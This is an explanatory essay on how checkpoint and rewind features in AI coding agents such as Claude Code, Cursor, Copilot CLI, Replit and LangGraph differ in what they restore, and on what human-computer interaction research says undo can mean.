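# Rewind, Restore and Time Travel: What the Names of AI Agent Checkpoint Features Lead Users to Expect

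## Agent checkpoints and the question their names raise

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work by reading and editing files, running commands and calling online services. Many of these products save records of the project, called checkpoints, while the agent works, so that a user who dislikes the result can go back. A restore brings back what a checkpoint holds. The user starts it with a button or command whose label (its name, icon or short text) varies by product, such as "undo", "restore checkpoint", "rewind", "roll back" or "time travel". All of these words describe a return to an earlier moment, but many of the controls restore only the conversation between user and agent and some of the project's files.

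The names matter because an agent can change many things besides files. If an agent empties a database table and the user presses "rewind", the table may or may not come back, and that word may be the only description of the feature the user sees at that moment.

### What a coding agent does in a session

A session begins when the user types a request, such as to fix some failing tests. A language model only produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, supplies tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. In an example from *How Claude Code works*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic to its coding agent, the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again. A longer task can take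 dozens of such actions.

The editing tool and the shell tool matter most for checkpoints. With an editing tool, the harness itself writes the change to a file, so it can copy the old contents first. With a shell tool, the harness passes the operating system a typed command, such as one that deletes or moves files, and reads the printed output. The command may affect any number of files, and the output need not list them. An agent with a shell can do anything the user could do from the command line, including installing software and altering the project's version history. Users can also connect the agent to outside services and a web browser.

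The technical report *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes three hazards of the open-source agent OpenDev: it can run arbitrary shell commands, overwrite files and start processes that keep running. Bui judged no single safeguard sufficient and built five, from instructions in the model's prompt to scripts that let a user block a tool call. OpenDev also logs file changes for rollback.

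Users do not have to watch each step. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. In automatic mode, it asks far less often because a separate classifier checks most actions and stops those it rates as risky. Automatic mode has been the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code since version 2.1.283, so a user may well look at the work only once the agent has finished.

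### Why the makers added checkpoints

Programmers could already return to earlier versions of a project's files with Git, the usual version-control program, but they decide when to store each version (a "commit"). An agent can change many files between two commits, leaving no stored version to return to if the programmer wants to discard only the agent's last few steps. Checkpoints provide those versions by saving automatically.

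The makers also present checkpoints as a reason to supervise agents less closely. The documentation for Cline, an agent that works inside a code editor, describes checkpoints as a safety net and recommends them for experiments with automatic approval switched on. A later version, Cline's *Checkpoints*, says that instead of reviewing every change before approving it, the user can let the agent move fast and roll back, and that "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* (2025), which announced the feature for Claude Code, similarly says that checkpoints are meant to help users hand over tasks with confidence while keeping control. It recommends using them together with version control, since they cover the agent's edits but not the user's edits or shell commands. Anthropic's guide describes permissions as the companion mechanism,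 which limits what the agent may do, while checkpoints undo file changes afterwards.

Several products use Git to save checkpoints automatically in a "shadow" repository, separate from the programmer's own. The *Checkpointing* feature in Google's Gemini CLI saves after the user approves a file-changing tool and just before the tool runs. Cline saves after each tool use. Claude Code makes a checkpoint at every user prompt, according to Anthropic's page on checkpoints, so going back one checkpoint can cover many actions.

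### How the feature spread

An early forerunner is the /undo command in Aider, a terminal program for editing code with a language model. According to Aider's changelog, version 0.22.0 changed the command so that it also asks the model not to simply retry the discarded edit. The next version, 0.23.0, added support for an OpenAI model from January 2024, so /undo dates from about then or earlier. The command relies on the programmer's own Git history. As Aider's *Git integration* describes, the program first commits any changes the user has already made, to keep them separate from its own, and /undo then discards the last change.

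Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had checkpoints by the end of 2024. Geeky Gadgets' *Cursor AI code editor update*, a trade-press article, dates them to a September 2024 update. The company's changelog entry for December 17, 2024 confirms only that they existed by then, since it announced that checkpoints now survived a reload of the editor (Cursor, 2024). The same release added "Yolo Mode", in which the agent runs terminal commands automatically. The agent was still new, having first appeared, in an early version that could use the terminal, in the 0.43 release described in Cursor's *New Composer UI, Agent, Commit Messages*.

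Four days before Cursor's December release, the app-building service Replit launched an assistant that created checkpoints automatically. Users could roll back "with a single click", according to Replit's weekly changelog, *December 13, 2024* (2024). On May 16, 2025, Replit introduced the name "time travel" for moving through a project's history and exploring old versions without leaving the current development environment (Replit, 2025). It released this feature alongside previews that show the app at earlier stages without restoring anything.

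By February 9, 2025, Roo Code (2025), another agent for code editors, was already releasing fixes for its checkpoints. The feature reached a much larger audience on August 7, 2025, when Microsoft's *July 2025 (version 1.103)* (2025), the release notes for VS Code, introduced "chat checkpoints", on by default. Selecting one reverts changes in both the workspace (the project folder open in the editor) and the chat history, and the user can then redo what the restore removed. GitHub (2025), whose Copilot assistant runs in that editor, announced the feature the same day as a way to restore "workspace state and chat history". Anthropic announced its own checkpoints on September 29, 2025, with the command /rewind and a shortcut, pressing Escape twice.

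Larger software companies now document checkpoints too, including Salesforce and IBM, whose *Checkpoints* covers its agent Bob. Some of the wording has spread with the feature. Salesforce's *Checkpoints* opens with the same sentence as Cline's documentation, about automatic snapshots of the workspace after each step in a task, and gives the same worked example with the product's name changed.

### The layers an agent can change

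World state is everything the agent's actions can change: files, running programs, databases, remote services and what other people have received. The restore scope is everything a restore returns to its earlier condition. A side effect is a change an action makes outside the state the checkpoint records.

Suppose that the owner of an online shop asks an agent to add a birthday field to the customer page. In the course of one session, changes could land in seven different layers:

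- Files the agent changes with its editing tools: it adds the birthday box to the page's source file.
- Files the agent changes with shell commands: it runs a command that deletes a folder of old page templates.
- The user's own edits: while the agent works, the owner corrects a spelling mistake on the page by hand.
- Databases: the agent adds a birthday column to the customer table and removes a column that looks unused.
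- Remote services: it publishes the new page through the company that hosts the shop.
- Other people: it sends a test message, which lands in forty customers' inboxes.
- The conversation: the product keeps a record of the request, the agent's commands and their results.

Going back means something different for each of these. A program returns a file to its earlier condition by writing the old contents over the new. Restoring a database from a backup removes the unwanted change, but also any orders that customers have placed since the backup. The owner can publish the old page again, though some visitors will have seen the new one. Nobody can take back an email that a customer has read. The owner presumably wants to keep the spelling correction, and restoring everything to its earlier state would destroy it, so a wider scope is not always better.

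The conversation is a separate layer because the model works from it. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a file on the user's computer. The rewind menu reads from that file and lets the user restore the code, the conversation or both. If the user restores only the conversation, the agent's later edits stay on disk, but the model continues from a conversation that no longer mentions them. Restoring only the code leaves the conversation describing edits that the files no longer contain.

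### Label, belief and behaviour

The names raise the questions of what a user would take the label to mean, what that user would then expect the control to restore, and what it actually restores.

Each part of the question needs its own kind of evidence. Documentation and testing can establish what a control does. Evidence for the ordinary meaning of "rewind" comes from general usage and from the older devices and programs that people know the word from. What a given user believed is the hardest to establish, because a belief about a feature's scope may not come from its label. It may come from a launch post, a colleague, decades of "undo" in word processors, or a disclosure, which is a longer explanation in the interface of what the feature does and does not do.

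Kiro is a coding tool with its own agent. *Never lose your way*, the launch post for its checkpoints, says that the "Restore" button "rolls back everything", then defines "everything" in the same sentence as the agent's file changes and the conversation history. A reader who stops at "everything" may expect the button to undo more than that.

A restore can disappoint a user because of a label problem, where the control works as designed but the user expected more, or because of a defect, where the control fails to do what its makers intended. Suppose an agent in Claude Code deletes a folder of pictures with a shell command, the user rewinds, and the pictures stay missing. Anthropic tells users on its checkpoints page that rewinding cannot undo file changes made by shell commands, so the control has worked as designed, and if the user expected the pictures back, this is a label problem. It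 would be a defect if the agent had changed an ordinary file with its editing tool and rewinding to a point before the change left the change in place. In both cases, the user might make the same complaint, "I rewound and my work is still broken."

Engineers fix a defect in the code, and renaming the feature would not help. If the name is the problem, the makers can change it, add a disclosure, or widen the feature's scope to match it. A complaint about a defect also shows little about what the name led users to expect. To classify a complaint, one has to know in which layer the user lost something, how the agent made the change, and what scope the makers had stated for that version of the product.

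A bug can also make a control revert too much. Aider's changelog for version 0.27.0 lists a fix to /undo, which had been overwriting uncommitted changes in files outside the last commit. After the fix, the command reverted only the files in that commit.

The same symptom can be intended in some cases and unintended in others. In *"Restore checkpoint" missing*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, CK24 reported that the option to restore had disappeared. Cursor replied that, by design, the option appears only for turns in which the agent applied file changes, but that in long or reopened chats it often fails to appear even where a checkpoint exists, which "isn't intended behavior".

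Other cases are harder to classify. In August 2025 a Cursor user filed a report titled *'Restore Checkpoint' permanently destroys change history*. The dialog shown before a restore included the text "you can always undo this later", but the user found no way to undo the restore, although it had previously been possible to reapply changes after rolling them back. If Cursor still intended restores to be reversible, the control was defective, but if the company had deliberately removed that ability, the control worked as designed and the dialog text was out of date.

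## What a restore brings back and what it leaves changed

A restore can return only what the checkpoint holds, which depends on how the checkpoint is built. The four main methods are copying each file before the agent edits it, committing the project to a hidden Git repository, taking a snapshot of the whole workspace, and saving the state of the program that runs the agent, then running it again from there.

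Suppose the owner of the online shop asks the agent to set up a birthday offer, and the agent takes six actions:

1. It adds a birthday box to the customer page with its editing tool.
2. It deletes the folder of old page templates with a shell command.
3. It starts a subagent, a second agent that does part of the job in a conversation of its own, and the subagent edits a test with an editing tool.
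4. It removes a column from the development database, a copy of the shop's data for trying things out.
5. It publishes the birthday form as a package on a public registry, where other programmers can download it.
6. It emails forty customers about the offer.

The owner dislikes the result and restores the checkpoint from just before the request.

### Copies of the files an agent edits

According to the documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for programmers who build agents on Claude Code, the SDK backs up a file before the Write, Edit or NotebookEdit tool changes it. Each prompt that starts a turn has an identifier, which serves as a restore point. On a rewind, Claude Code deletes the files it has created since the restore point and returns the files it modified to their contents at that point.

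Kiro's code editor works in much the same way. According to *Checkpoints and rewind*, it copies a file's contents each time the agent modifies the file with a built-in tool.

This method misses changes that reach the disk by another route, such as a shell command, so the shop's deleted templates stay missing in both Claude Code and Kiro. Kiro also misses file changes made by MCP tools, which are outside programs that connect to an agent through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic describes one exception in the SDK. A rewind does undo a shell command's change to a file if a tool such as Write or Edit had already modified that file in the main conversation, because a backup already exists.

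Subagents use the same editing tools as the main agent, but Anthropic says Claude Code usually leaves their edits out of the session's checkpoints. It does include edits made by a skill (a packaged set of instructions) that runs as a separate fork in the foreground, during the main agent's turn. For other subagents, Anthropic tells users to revert the edits with Git. Checkpoints based on file copies could cover these edits too. OpenDev, for example, logs file changes for rollback. According to Bui, its subagents receive only three of the main agent's services, but one is the undo manager, which suggests that their edits can enter the same log.

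Claude Code also now skips linked files when it rewinds, and warns the user how many it skipped. A symbolic link points to a file somewhere else, and a hard link is a second name for the same file. Before version 2.1.216, a rewind wrote and deleted through these links, so it could alter files outside the project. Skipping links protects those files, but it also means that a rewind doesn't restore project files that are links, such as those the package manager pnpm creates.

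A restore can also miss files because of size limits. GitHub's Copilot CLI, the command-line version of its agent, now captures the files that Copilot changes in each turn. According to GitHub, it skips files larger than 10 MB and captures no files for a turn that changes more than 500. An agent that renames a function throughout a large project could exceed that limit, and the user would be unable to restore files for that turn.

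### Hidden Git repositories

A Git commit can record all the files in a folder, no matter who changed them or how, and so can a commit in a shadow repository. Kiro describes an experimental feature of its command-line program that uses a shadow repository. When a session starts inside a Git project, the program creates a temporary "bare" repository, which stores versions but has no working copy of the files. It saves a snapshot for each turn of the conversation, with finer checkpoints for the tool calls within a turn. The user can compare any two snapshots before choosing one to restore.

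A commit can cover the whole folder, so this method can bring back the deleted templates, depending on when the program commits. Salesforce says that its agent, Agentforce, creates a checkpoint after each tool use, including commands. IBM's Bob creates one when a task begins and before it modifies files, but not automatically before it runs commands. In the shop, Bob's checkpoint from the start of the task would contain the templates, so the owner could restore the folder. But if the owner had added a template by hand after the last checkpoint and before the agent deleted the folder, no commit would contain it.

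The AI company Nous Research tries to close that gap in its Hermes agent. The company's *Checkpoints and Rollback* lists shell commands that trigger a checkpoint before they run, including those that delete, move or overwrite files. A list like this works only when the danger is recognisable from the command's text. If the agent ran one of the shop's own scripts and the script deleted the folder, the command would not match the list, although an earlier edit in the same turn might already have triggered a checkpoint.

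Restores from a shadow repository also differ in what they do with new files. Kiro's command-line program has two restore modes. The default restores modified and deleted files but keeps files created since the checkpoint. The "--hard" option also deletes the new files it has tracked, so that the folder matches the checkpoint. After a default restore, the folder can therefore hold old and new files that never existed together before.

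Kiro does not track files outside the working directory, and it deletes the shadow repository when the session ends. An owner who finds a problem after that has no checkpoint to restore.

### Snapshots of the whole workspace

Until the summer of 2026, Copilot CLI restored the whole workspace. According to GitHub's June 2026 documentation, the program took a snapshot each time the user entered a prompt. On a rewind, it checked out the Git commit and branch recorded in the snapshot, removed files created since, and returned changed files to their earlier state, including their permissions. It then cut the conversation back to the same point and deleted the selected snapshot and all later ones. Rewinding worked only in a Git repository with at least one commit, and GitHub warned that users could not undo it.

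This design would have brought back the shop's templates, because it reverted the effects of shell commands on the workspace. It also reverted the user's own edits and deleted any files the user had created in the meantime.

On August 7, 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that /rewind no longer needed Git and now restored "files Copilot changed while preserving subsequent edits". A user who had learned in June that /rewind would discard their own later edits was wrong by mid-August. They could not have known this from the command's name, which stayed the same even though the command now reverted less.

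Replit's checkpoints, by contrast, include the most. Its users build and run their apps in Replit's own environment, and *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* lists the contents of a checkpoint as all project files, installed packages, configuration, the conversation with the agent, the agent's stored knowledge of the project, and the contents of the database. A rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects it under additional options, and even then it restores only the development database. The production database, which holds the data of the app's real users, has a separate procedure for restoring it to a chosen moment.

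Replit also lets the user roll forward to a later checkpoint. If the user makes new changes after a rollback, the later checkpoints become part of an alternate branch of the project's history.

A snapshot can also cover a whole machine. Software that runs a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, can save the machine's memory and disk, so a restore brings back running programs too. Agents that work on a remote machine do not always have a restore option. In the forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, Cursor's staff explain that cloud agents have no restore button by design, because they make their changes remotely, outside the user's local workspace.

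### Saved program state that runs again

LangGraph is a software library for building agents, made by the company LangChain. A programmer describes the agent as a graph of steps, or "nodes", each of which might call a language model, request something from an online service or wait for a person's answer. LangGraph saves the program's state as the program runs, and each saved state is a checkpoint.

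LangChain's *Use time travel* describes two ways of returning to an earlier checkpoint. In a replay, the programmer starts the graph again from that checkpoint. LangGraph does not repeat the nodes before the checkpoint, because it has saved their results, but it runs every node after it again. LangChain states that "LLM calls, API requests, and interrupts fire again and may return different results." In a fork, the programmer changes some of the saved values before continuing the graph from there. The change creates a new checkpoint on a separate branch and leaves the original history as it was.

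If a programmer had built the shop's agent with LangGraph, with one node for each of the six actions, and replayed it from the start, the edit to the page would run a second time. The commands to delete the templates folder and the database column would find nothing to delete. The registry might refuse a second package with the same version number. Forty customers would get the email again. A replay from the checkpoint just before the email would resend only the email. A replay from the final checkpoint does nothing, because no steps remain.

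An "interrupt", a point where the graph pauses for a person's input, can limit the damage. LangGraph always triggers interrupts again on a replay, so a program that pauses for approval before sending the email will pause again.

Grouping steps can make a restore repeat more actions. By default, LangGraph treats a subgraph, a smaller graph nested inside a larger one, as a single step with a single checkpoint in the parent graph. If one subgraph sends the email and then records it in a spreadsheet, the programmer cannot go back to a point between the two, so repeating the spreadsheet step also sends the email again.

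### Restore scope by product

The table shows what a restore covers in each product, according to its maker's documentation on the date shown. Cursor's entry is the oldest, but in a later forum thread, *Cursor 3*, Cursor's staff say that checkpoints in version 3 work as before.

| Product and documentation | Words on the control | What returns | What does not | How long checkpoints last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
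| Claude Code: Anthropic, September 2026 | "/rewind", then "Restore code", "Restore conversation" or both | Files that the main agent changed with editing tools; the conversation | Shell changes, most subagent edits, most outside edits, linked files | File copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, for about 30 days after the last save |
| Cursor: Cursor, November 2025 | "Restore Checkpoint" | The agent's changes to the code | Manual edits; terminal commands not mentioned | Automatic clean-up, no period given |
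| Copilot CLI: GitHub, September 2026 | "Rewind" | The conversation, with or without the files Copilot changed | Files the user has edited since, files over 10 MB, all files from a turn that changed more than 500 | No period given; a rewind discards the later ones |
| Replit: Replit, August 2026 | "Rollback to here" | Project files, installed packages, configuration, conversation; development database if selected | Production database | No period given; later ones remain for rolling forward |
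| Kiro editor: Kiro, November 2026 | "Restore" | Files that the agent changed with built-in tools; the conversation | Changes by shell commands and MCP tools | No period given |
| Kiro command line: Kiro, November 2026 | "/rewind" | An earlier point in the conversation, as a new session | All files | No period given; the original session remains |
| LangGraph: LangChain, November 2026 | "Time travel" (replay or fork) | The program's saved state | Effects outside that state; later steps run again | No period given; the original history remains after a fork |

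The /rewind command restores different things in different tools. In Claude Code, the user can apply it to files, the conversation or both. Copilot CLI can restore the conversation alone but not the files alone. In Kiro's command-line program, /rewind never changes files, and the experimental file restore uses a separate command, "/checkpoint restore". Someone who moves from Claude Code to Kiro and types /rewind to get a file back will get a new conversation, with the file unchanged.

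Because of retention limits, a rewind may also bring back less than its name leads a user to expect. Claude Code saves its checkpoints with the conversation, so the user can still run /rewind after resuming an old session. But if Claude Code has already deleted the file copies, the rewind can fail with a message that it restored no files. The list of past prompts may therefore go back further than the saved files.

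### What remains of the six actions

The next table shows what happens to the shop in each product, assuming the development database runs as a separate program outside the project folder. The Replit results are for an agent working in the development environment, and the LangGraph results are for a replay from before the first action.

| Action | Claude Code | Cursor | Copilot CLI | Replit | Kiro editor | LangGraph |
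|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to the page | Undone | Undone | Undone | Undone | Undone | Runs again |
| Deleted templates | Still missing | Not documented | Unclear | Back | Still missing | Command runs again |
| Subagent's edit to a test | Usually stays | Not documented | Not documented | Undone | Not documented | Runs again |
| Database change | Stays | Stays | Stays | Undone if selected | Stays | Attempted again |
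| Published package | Stays public | Stays public | Stays public | Stays public | Stays public | Attempted again |
| Email | Stays sent | Stays sent | Stays sent | Stays sent | Stays sent | Sent again |

Replit undoes the most actions, four of the six if the owner selects the database and three if not. The only packages it restores are those installed in the project, so the package the agent published remains on the public registry.

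It is unclear what happens to the templates in Copilot CLI because GitHub's current page contradicts itself. The main text describes a restore limited to files that Copilot changed, while a warning left over from the old design still describes one that covers the entire workspace, including changes from shell commands. For Cursor, the only evidence is a user's report in the forum thread *Lost dozens of files*. According to the report, the agent had moved the app's code to another folder with a command, and when the user restored a checkpoint, the files disappeared from the new folder without returning to the old one.

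The database result would be different if the shop kept its development data in a single file inside the project, as small projects often do. A snapshot of the whole workspace would include that file like any other, unless it exceeded a size limit. A record of the agent's own edits would still miss any change the agent made to the file through a shell command.

The products also differ in how they treat the owner's own work, such as the spelling correction made by hand on the customer page that the agent had edited. Kiro warns that restoring an earlier checkpoint loses manual edits to files it has copied, so the owner loses both the birthday box and the correction. Claude Code would probably give the same result, since it writes the page's old contents back. A restore that copies whole files back cannot keep one change and drop the other. Copilot CLI compares the file with what Copilot last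 wrote, finds a difference and skips the file, so the correction survives, but so does the birthday box that the owner wanted to remove. Nous Research says that the Hermes agent's ordinary rollback keeps the user's hand-edits, and it offers a separate option for restoring everything.

### Rewinding the agent's memory and rewinding its environment

Within a session, the agent's memory is the conversation, and its environment is the world state. A product can restore either one without the other because it stores them separately. In the Cursor forum thread *Rewind doesn't work when opening old chats in CLI*, a user was running the command-line agent in a container, an isolated environment that the user can delete and recreate. Cursor's staff explained that rewinding the code depends on the file state, so it would fail if the user recreated the container. The user could still rewind the conversation.

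Rewinding an agent's memory is much easier than undoing its actions. In *Quine*, Ke (2026) built agents directly as processes, the units in which an operating system runs programs. Such an agent can clear its own memory by using a standard operating-system call to replace itself with a fresh copy of the same program, but the files it has written stay on disk. Ke found no equivalent for undoing actions, and named "revisable time" as one of two things the operating system's process model lacks for agents.

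Kiro's editor rewinds the conversation together with the files so that, in the company's words, "the agent's understanding matches the restored file state". This makes sense for files, because the agent might otherwise build on a birthday box that no longer exists. But rewinding the conversation also removes the record of actions whose effects remain. When the shop owner uses Copilot CLI to restore both files and conversation, the program removes all messages and tool calls after the chosen point, so the model's input no longer includes any record of packages published or messages sent to customers since then.

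An agent can check a file by reading it, but the project folder may have no record that forty people have received an email. After restoring a conversation, both Claude Code and Copilot CLI put the original prompt back into the input field for the user to edit or resend. If the user resends it unchanged, the agent may well do the whole job again, including sending the email. LangGraph repeats the email for a different reason, which is that a replay runs the later steps again. In Claude Code and Copilot CLI, the cause is the missing record, which the user can supply by adding to the prompt that the email has already gone out.

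Claude Code's menu shows the options that restore code only if the chosen checkpoint has tracked file changes to revert. If the agent had done nothing except delete the templates by command, change the database, publish the package and send the email, the menu would offer only to restore the conversation or to summarise part of it. Restoring the conversation would undo none of those effects and would remove the model's record of them.

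Where there are tracked edits, the owner can choose "Restore code" and keep the conversation. The SDK's file rewind also keeps it. The model's input then still includes the email, along with edits that are no longer in the files. The agent can discover the missing edits by reopening the files, so this mismatch is probably the safer one after an action that cannot be undone. Kiro's fork keeps the full record in the original session, which stays unchanged, but the new conversation starts without the later messages.

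### Why a sent message stays sent

A restore changes only storage that the checkpointing program can reach. Once an email arrives at a customer's mail server, restoring the owner's disk does not affect the copy there.

Engineers of distributed systems, in which several computers work together by exchanging messages, call this the output commit problem. Each computer saves a checkpoint from time to time and, after a crash, restarts from the latest one. Suppose computer A saves a checkpoint at noon, sends an instruction to computer B at 12:05 and crashes at 12:10. A restarts in its noon state, with no record of having sent the instruction, but B has already acted on it. The recovery software can repair this mismatch by returning B to a checkpoint from before the instruction arrived. If B has sent messages since that checkpoint, their recipients may have to go back too.

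This works only as long as the recovery software controls every computer involved. If A's instruction had gone to a cash machine, and the machine had paid out a hundred euros, the software could not take the customer back to 12:04. Such systems therefore delay each output to the outside world until they have saved enough information to be sure that no later recovery will have to return to a state from before that output.

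A better checkpoint does not solve the problem. Restoring even a perfect snapshot of the shop owner's computer, including the disk, running programs and memory, would bring back a mail program with the message still waiting to be sent. The forty customers would still have the message in their inboxes.

The solution for crashes also does not carry over directly to a user's restore. After a crash, engineers want the system to return to a state in which it has sent the email, so that its records match the outside world. A user who presses "rewind" wants a state in which the agent never sent it, but once the email has gone out, restoring that state would make the records wrong. The product has to prevent this conflict beforehand, either by holding the email until the user accepts the work or by not letting any restore go back past the moment of sending.

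There are more familiar ways to prevent repeated output. The program can record, somewhere a replay will not reset, that it has sent the email, and check that record before sending. It can also attach a unique number to each request so that the receiving service discards duplicates. Either method would keep customers from getting a second email after a LangGraph replay, but neither would undo the sending of the first.

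Holding output until the owner approves works for the email, since a birthday offer can usually wait an hour. It works less well for the package. The agent may need to publish the package to test whether the shop can install it from the registry, and until then it can't finish the work the owner is supposed to review.

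## What undo can mean: models from human-computer interaction

No restore can take back an email, and even within a single document it is hard to define what "undo" should do. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, worked on this problem in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly with text editors and word processors. They identified several ways a program's undo can differ from what the user expects, most of which also arise with agent checkpoints.

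### Undo as an intention and as a function

In *Giving undo attention*, Abowd and Dix (1992) studied undo in editors that several people use at once. They came to regard undo as something the user intends and the system should support, rather than as a command for programmers to implement. In *Reflections on Undo*, a formal study of single-user programs, Mancini, Dix and Levialdi explain that undo is the user's intention to recover a past situation, while for the system it is a function that does one particular thing when called.

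A user can carry out the intention to undo something without using the undo function, for example by pressing backspace after typing a wrong letter. Similarly, the shop owner who dislikes the birthday box can ask the agent to remove it. The function can also run without fulfilling the intention, as when a rewind in Claude Code leaves the deleted page templates missing. Because a label such as "undo" refers to both the intention and the function, a user can easily assume that the function covers everything they want back.

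Undo works differently in different programs. Mancini and colleagues found that only a weak definition covered all the versions they knew: undo lets the user reach some earlier state. Some programs return only to the state before the last command, while others let the user go back step by step or pick an earlier state from a list. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Errors and User Control* (2011), a class exercise on interface design, has students experiment with a web browser's text boxes to find out whether the boxes share one undo history, what counts as one step, and whether undo also restores selections and cursor positions.

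Even "cancel the last action" has more than one meaning. Mancini, Dix and Levialdi (1997), in *Dealing with Undo*, ask what should happen if a user types a word, scrolls the page and then applies undo. Undo could reverse the scroll, which was the last action, or the typing, which was the last action to change the document. With an agent, the last action could be one file edit, one shell command or everything since the user's last prompt, depending on how often the product saves a checkpoint.

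### Three lists of commands

Archer, Conway and Schneider (1984), in *User Recovery and Reversal in Interactive Systems*, whose references include H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, proposed one of the most influential models of undo. It uses three lists:

- The User History holds everything the user has done, including each undo and redo.
- The Active Script holds the commands that count towards the document as it now stands.
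- The Pending Script holds the commands that undo has removed and redo can bring back.

Mancini and colleagues illustrate the model with a user who starts with an empty document, types "hi", types "everybody", and then applies undo and redo.

| Step | User History | Active Script | Document | Pending Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type "hi" | type "hi" | type "hi" | hi | empty |
| Type "everybody" | type "hi", type "everybody" | type "hi", type "everybody" | hi everybody | empty |
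| Undo | type "hi", type "everybody", undo | type "hi" | hi | type "everybody" |
| Redo | type "hi", type "everybody", undo, redo | type "hi", type "everybody" | hi everybody | empty |

After the undo, the document is the same as it was after the user typed "hi", but the User History has two more entries and the Pending Script holds a command that was not there before. The program has therefore reached a new state in which the document looks as it did earlier. The lists describe how an editor behaves, and a real editor need not store them in this form.

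In an agent product, the conversation is the closest thing to the User History, since it records what the agent has done. Restoring only the files works like undo in this model, because it changes which actions count towards the state of the files and leaves the record intact. The model does not allow a restore that also shortens the conversation, since the User History only grows.

### Why undo cannot cancel every command, itself included

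It seems natural to define undo by saying that a command followed by undo is the same as doing nothing. If undo is a command like any other, then undo followed by undo should also be the same as doing nothing. Mancini and colleagues write these two rules as follows, where *c* is any ordinary command, *null* means doing nothing, and the sign ∼ means that one can replace the left side by the right side in any sequence of actions without ever noticing a difference:

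- *c*, undo ∼ null
- undo, undo ∼ null

An undo that obeys both rules is a strong undo. The authors show, drawing on Dix's earlier work, that only a system with at most two states can have one. The proof is short:

1. Start from any state, *s*. Take two commands, one that types "cat" and one that types "dog". Call the states they lead to *cat* and *dog*.
2. If the user types "cat" and applies undo, the system must return to *s*. If the user types "dog" and applies undo, it must also return to *s*.
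3. Suppose the user now applies undo again. If the user had typed "cat", the two undos cancel each other, so the system must be in the state *cat*.
4. If the user had typed "dog", the same reasoning puts the system in the state *dog*.
5. But the system was in state *s* both times before that last undo, and the same action from the same state must have the same result. So *cat* and *dog* are the same state.
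6. Nothing in the argument depends on which commands the user chose, so every command has the same effect from *s*. Undo could have been one of them, so every command does what undo does.
7. Undo applied twice returns the system to *s*. The system can therefore only switch back and forth between *s* and one other state, like a lamp with a single button.

The problem arises at step 2. If undo makes it as if the user had never typed the word, the system has no record of whether the word was "cat" or "dog", so a further undo cannot bring back the right one.

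### The document and the full state

Mancini and colleagues say many people object to this proof because they use a program that seems to disprove it. In the Unix text editor vi and in Microsoft Word 5, a second undo reverses the first. The researchers answer that "state" has two meanings. The state of the document is the state the program would have without undo. The full state also includes whatever the program stores to make undo possible.

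Suppose a program stores two versions of a document, the previous one and the current one. Each ordinary command saves the current version as the previous one before changing the document, and undo swaps the two. A user who types "hi" on a blank page has the pair (blank, "hi"). Typing "everybody" changes this to ("hi", "hi everybody"), and undo then gives ("hi everybody", "hi"). Undo has restored the document but not the full state, because the stored previous version is different. Another undo would now produce "hi everybody", whereas it would have produced a blank page when the document first said "hi".

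This suggests a weaker rule that real programs can satisfy, where a command followed by an undo restores the document, whatever else has changed. Mancini and colleagues call the mapping from the full state to the part that matters a projection, and the weaker rule holds only under that projection.

The theorem is about undo applied to itself and has no bearing on emails or databases. The proof also gives no evidence about what users believe.

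The distinction between the two kinds of state does carry over to agents. A system can be "back to the previous state" only with respect to a chosen set of things. In a word processor, the document is such an obvious choice that users seldom have to think about it. An agent can change many things, and no choice among them is as obvious. A user who expects everything back and a company that restores only the agent's file edits can both say the button returns to an earlier state. Users can learn which set the maker chose from the label "restore code", but not from "rewind" alone.

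### What happens to the work after the restore point

The theorem does apply when a user wants to reverse a restore. If a restore returned every record to its earlier state, including the list of checkpoints, the user would have no way to bring back the later work. Designers therefore have to decide how much history a restore should leave unchanged, and they have done this in several ways.

The simplest model is backtracking, in which each undo deletes the latest state and there is no redo. Copilot CLI works much like this, since a rewind discards the checkpoints after the chosen one. Mancini and colleagues show that with backtracking, a command followed by undo has the same effect as doing nothing, even on the full state. This is because backtracking keeps no trace of the command.

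Word 6 and the early web browser Netscape Navigator let users move back and forward through many steps, but doing something new discards the steps they had gone back over. Suppose a user enters commands 1, 2 and 3, undoes command 3 and then enters command 4. The program clears its redo list, and command 3 can't be recovered. Mancini and colleagues call such a moment a commitment point, because a decision the user could still have reversed becomes final. The user may not notice, since they were just carrying on with their work.

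Other systems keep the history as a tree, so command 3 remains on one branch and command 4 starts another. Replit's checkpoints work this way when a user makes changes after a rollback, and so does a fork in LangGraph.

The text editor Emacs keeps a single linear history and adds each undo to the end of it as a new action, which a later undo can reverse. If a user types "hi", types "everybody", undoes that, types "there" and then applies undo twice, the first undo removes "there" and the second brings back "everybody". Mancini and colleagues compare this to a video recorder that keeps recording while the user rewinds the tape. They thought a video metaphor might make the rule easier to understand, but they did not test this. They also say that no amount of experimenting with Emacs seems to reveal the rule, whereas Prakash and Knister (1994), in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative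 Systems*, write that in their experience most users find this kind of undo simple and intuitive. Neither group supports its claims with measurements, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

These arrangements matter when a user restores a checkpoint, types a new request, and then decides that the agent's original work was better. Replit still lets that user return to the original work, but Copilot CLI does not.

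### What Word users could predict

There is much more theory than evidence about users' expectations of undo. Peter Wright's group at the University of York ran the best-known experiments, which Wright, Monk and Harrison described in a 1992 technical report, *State, Display and Undo*. Later authors cite the report as showing that users have trouble predicting what undo will do, but their summaries don't give the number of participants, the tasks or any error rates.

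Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996) give the fullest summary in *Alas I am Undone*. They write that users of Word 5.1 could not always predict exactly what undo would do but still found it useful. *Reflections on Undo* adds that these were experienced users and that Word's undo was relatively simple.

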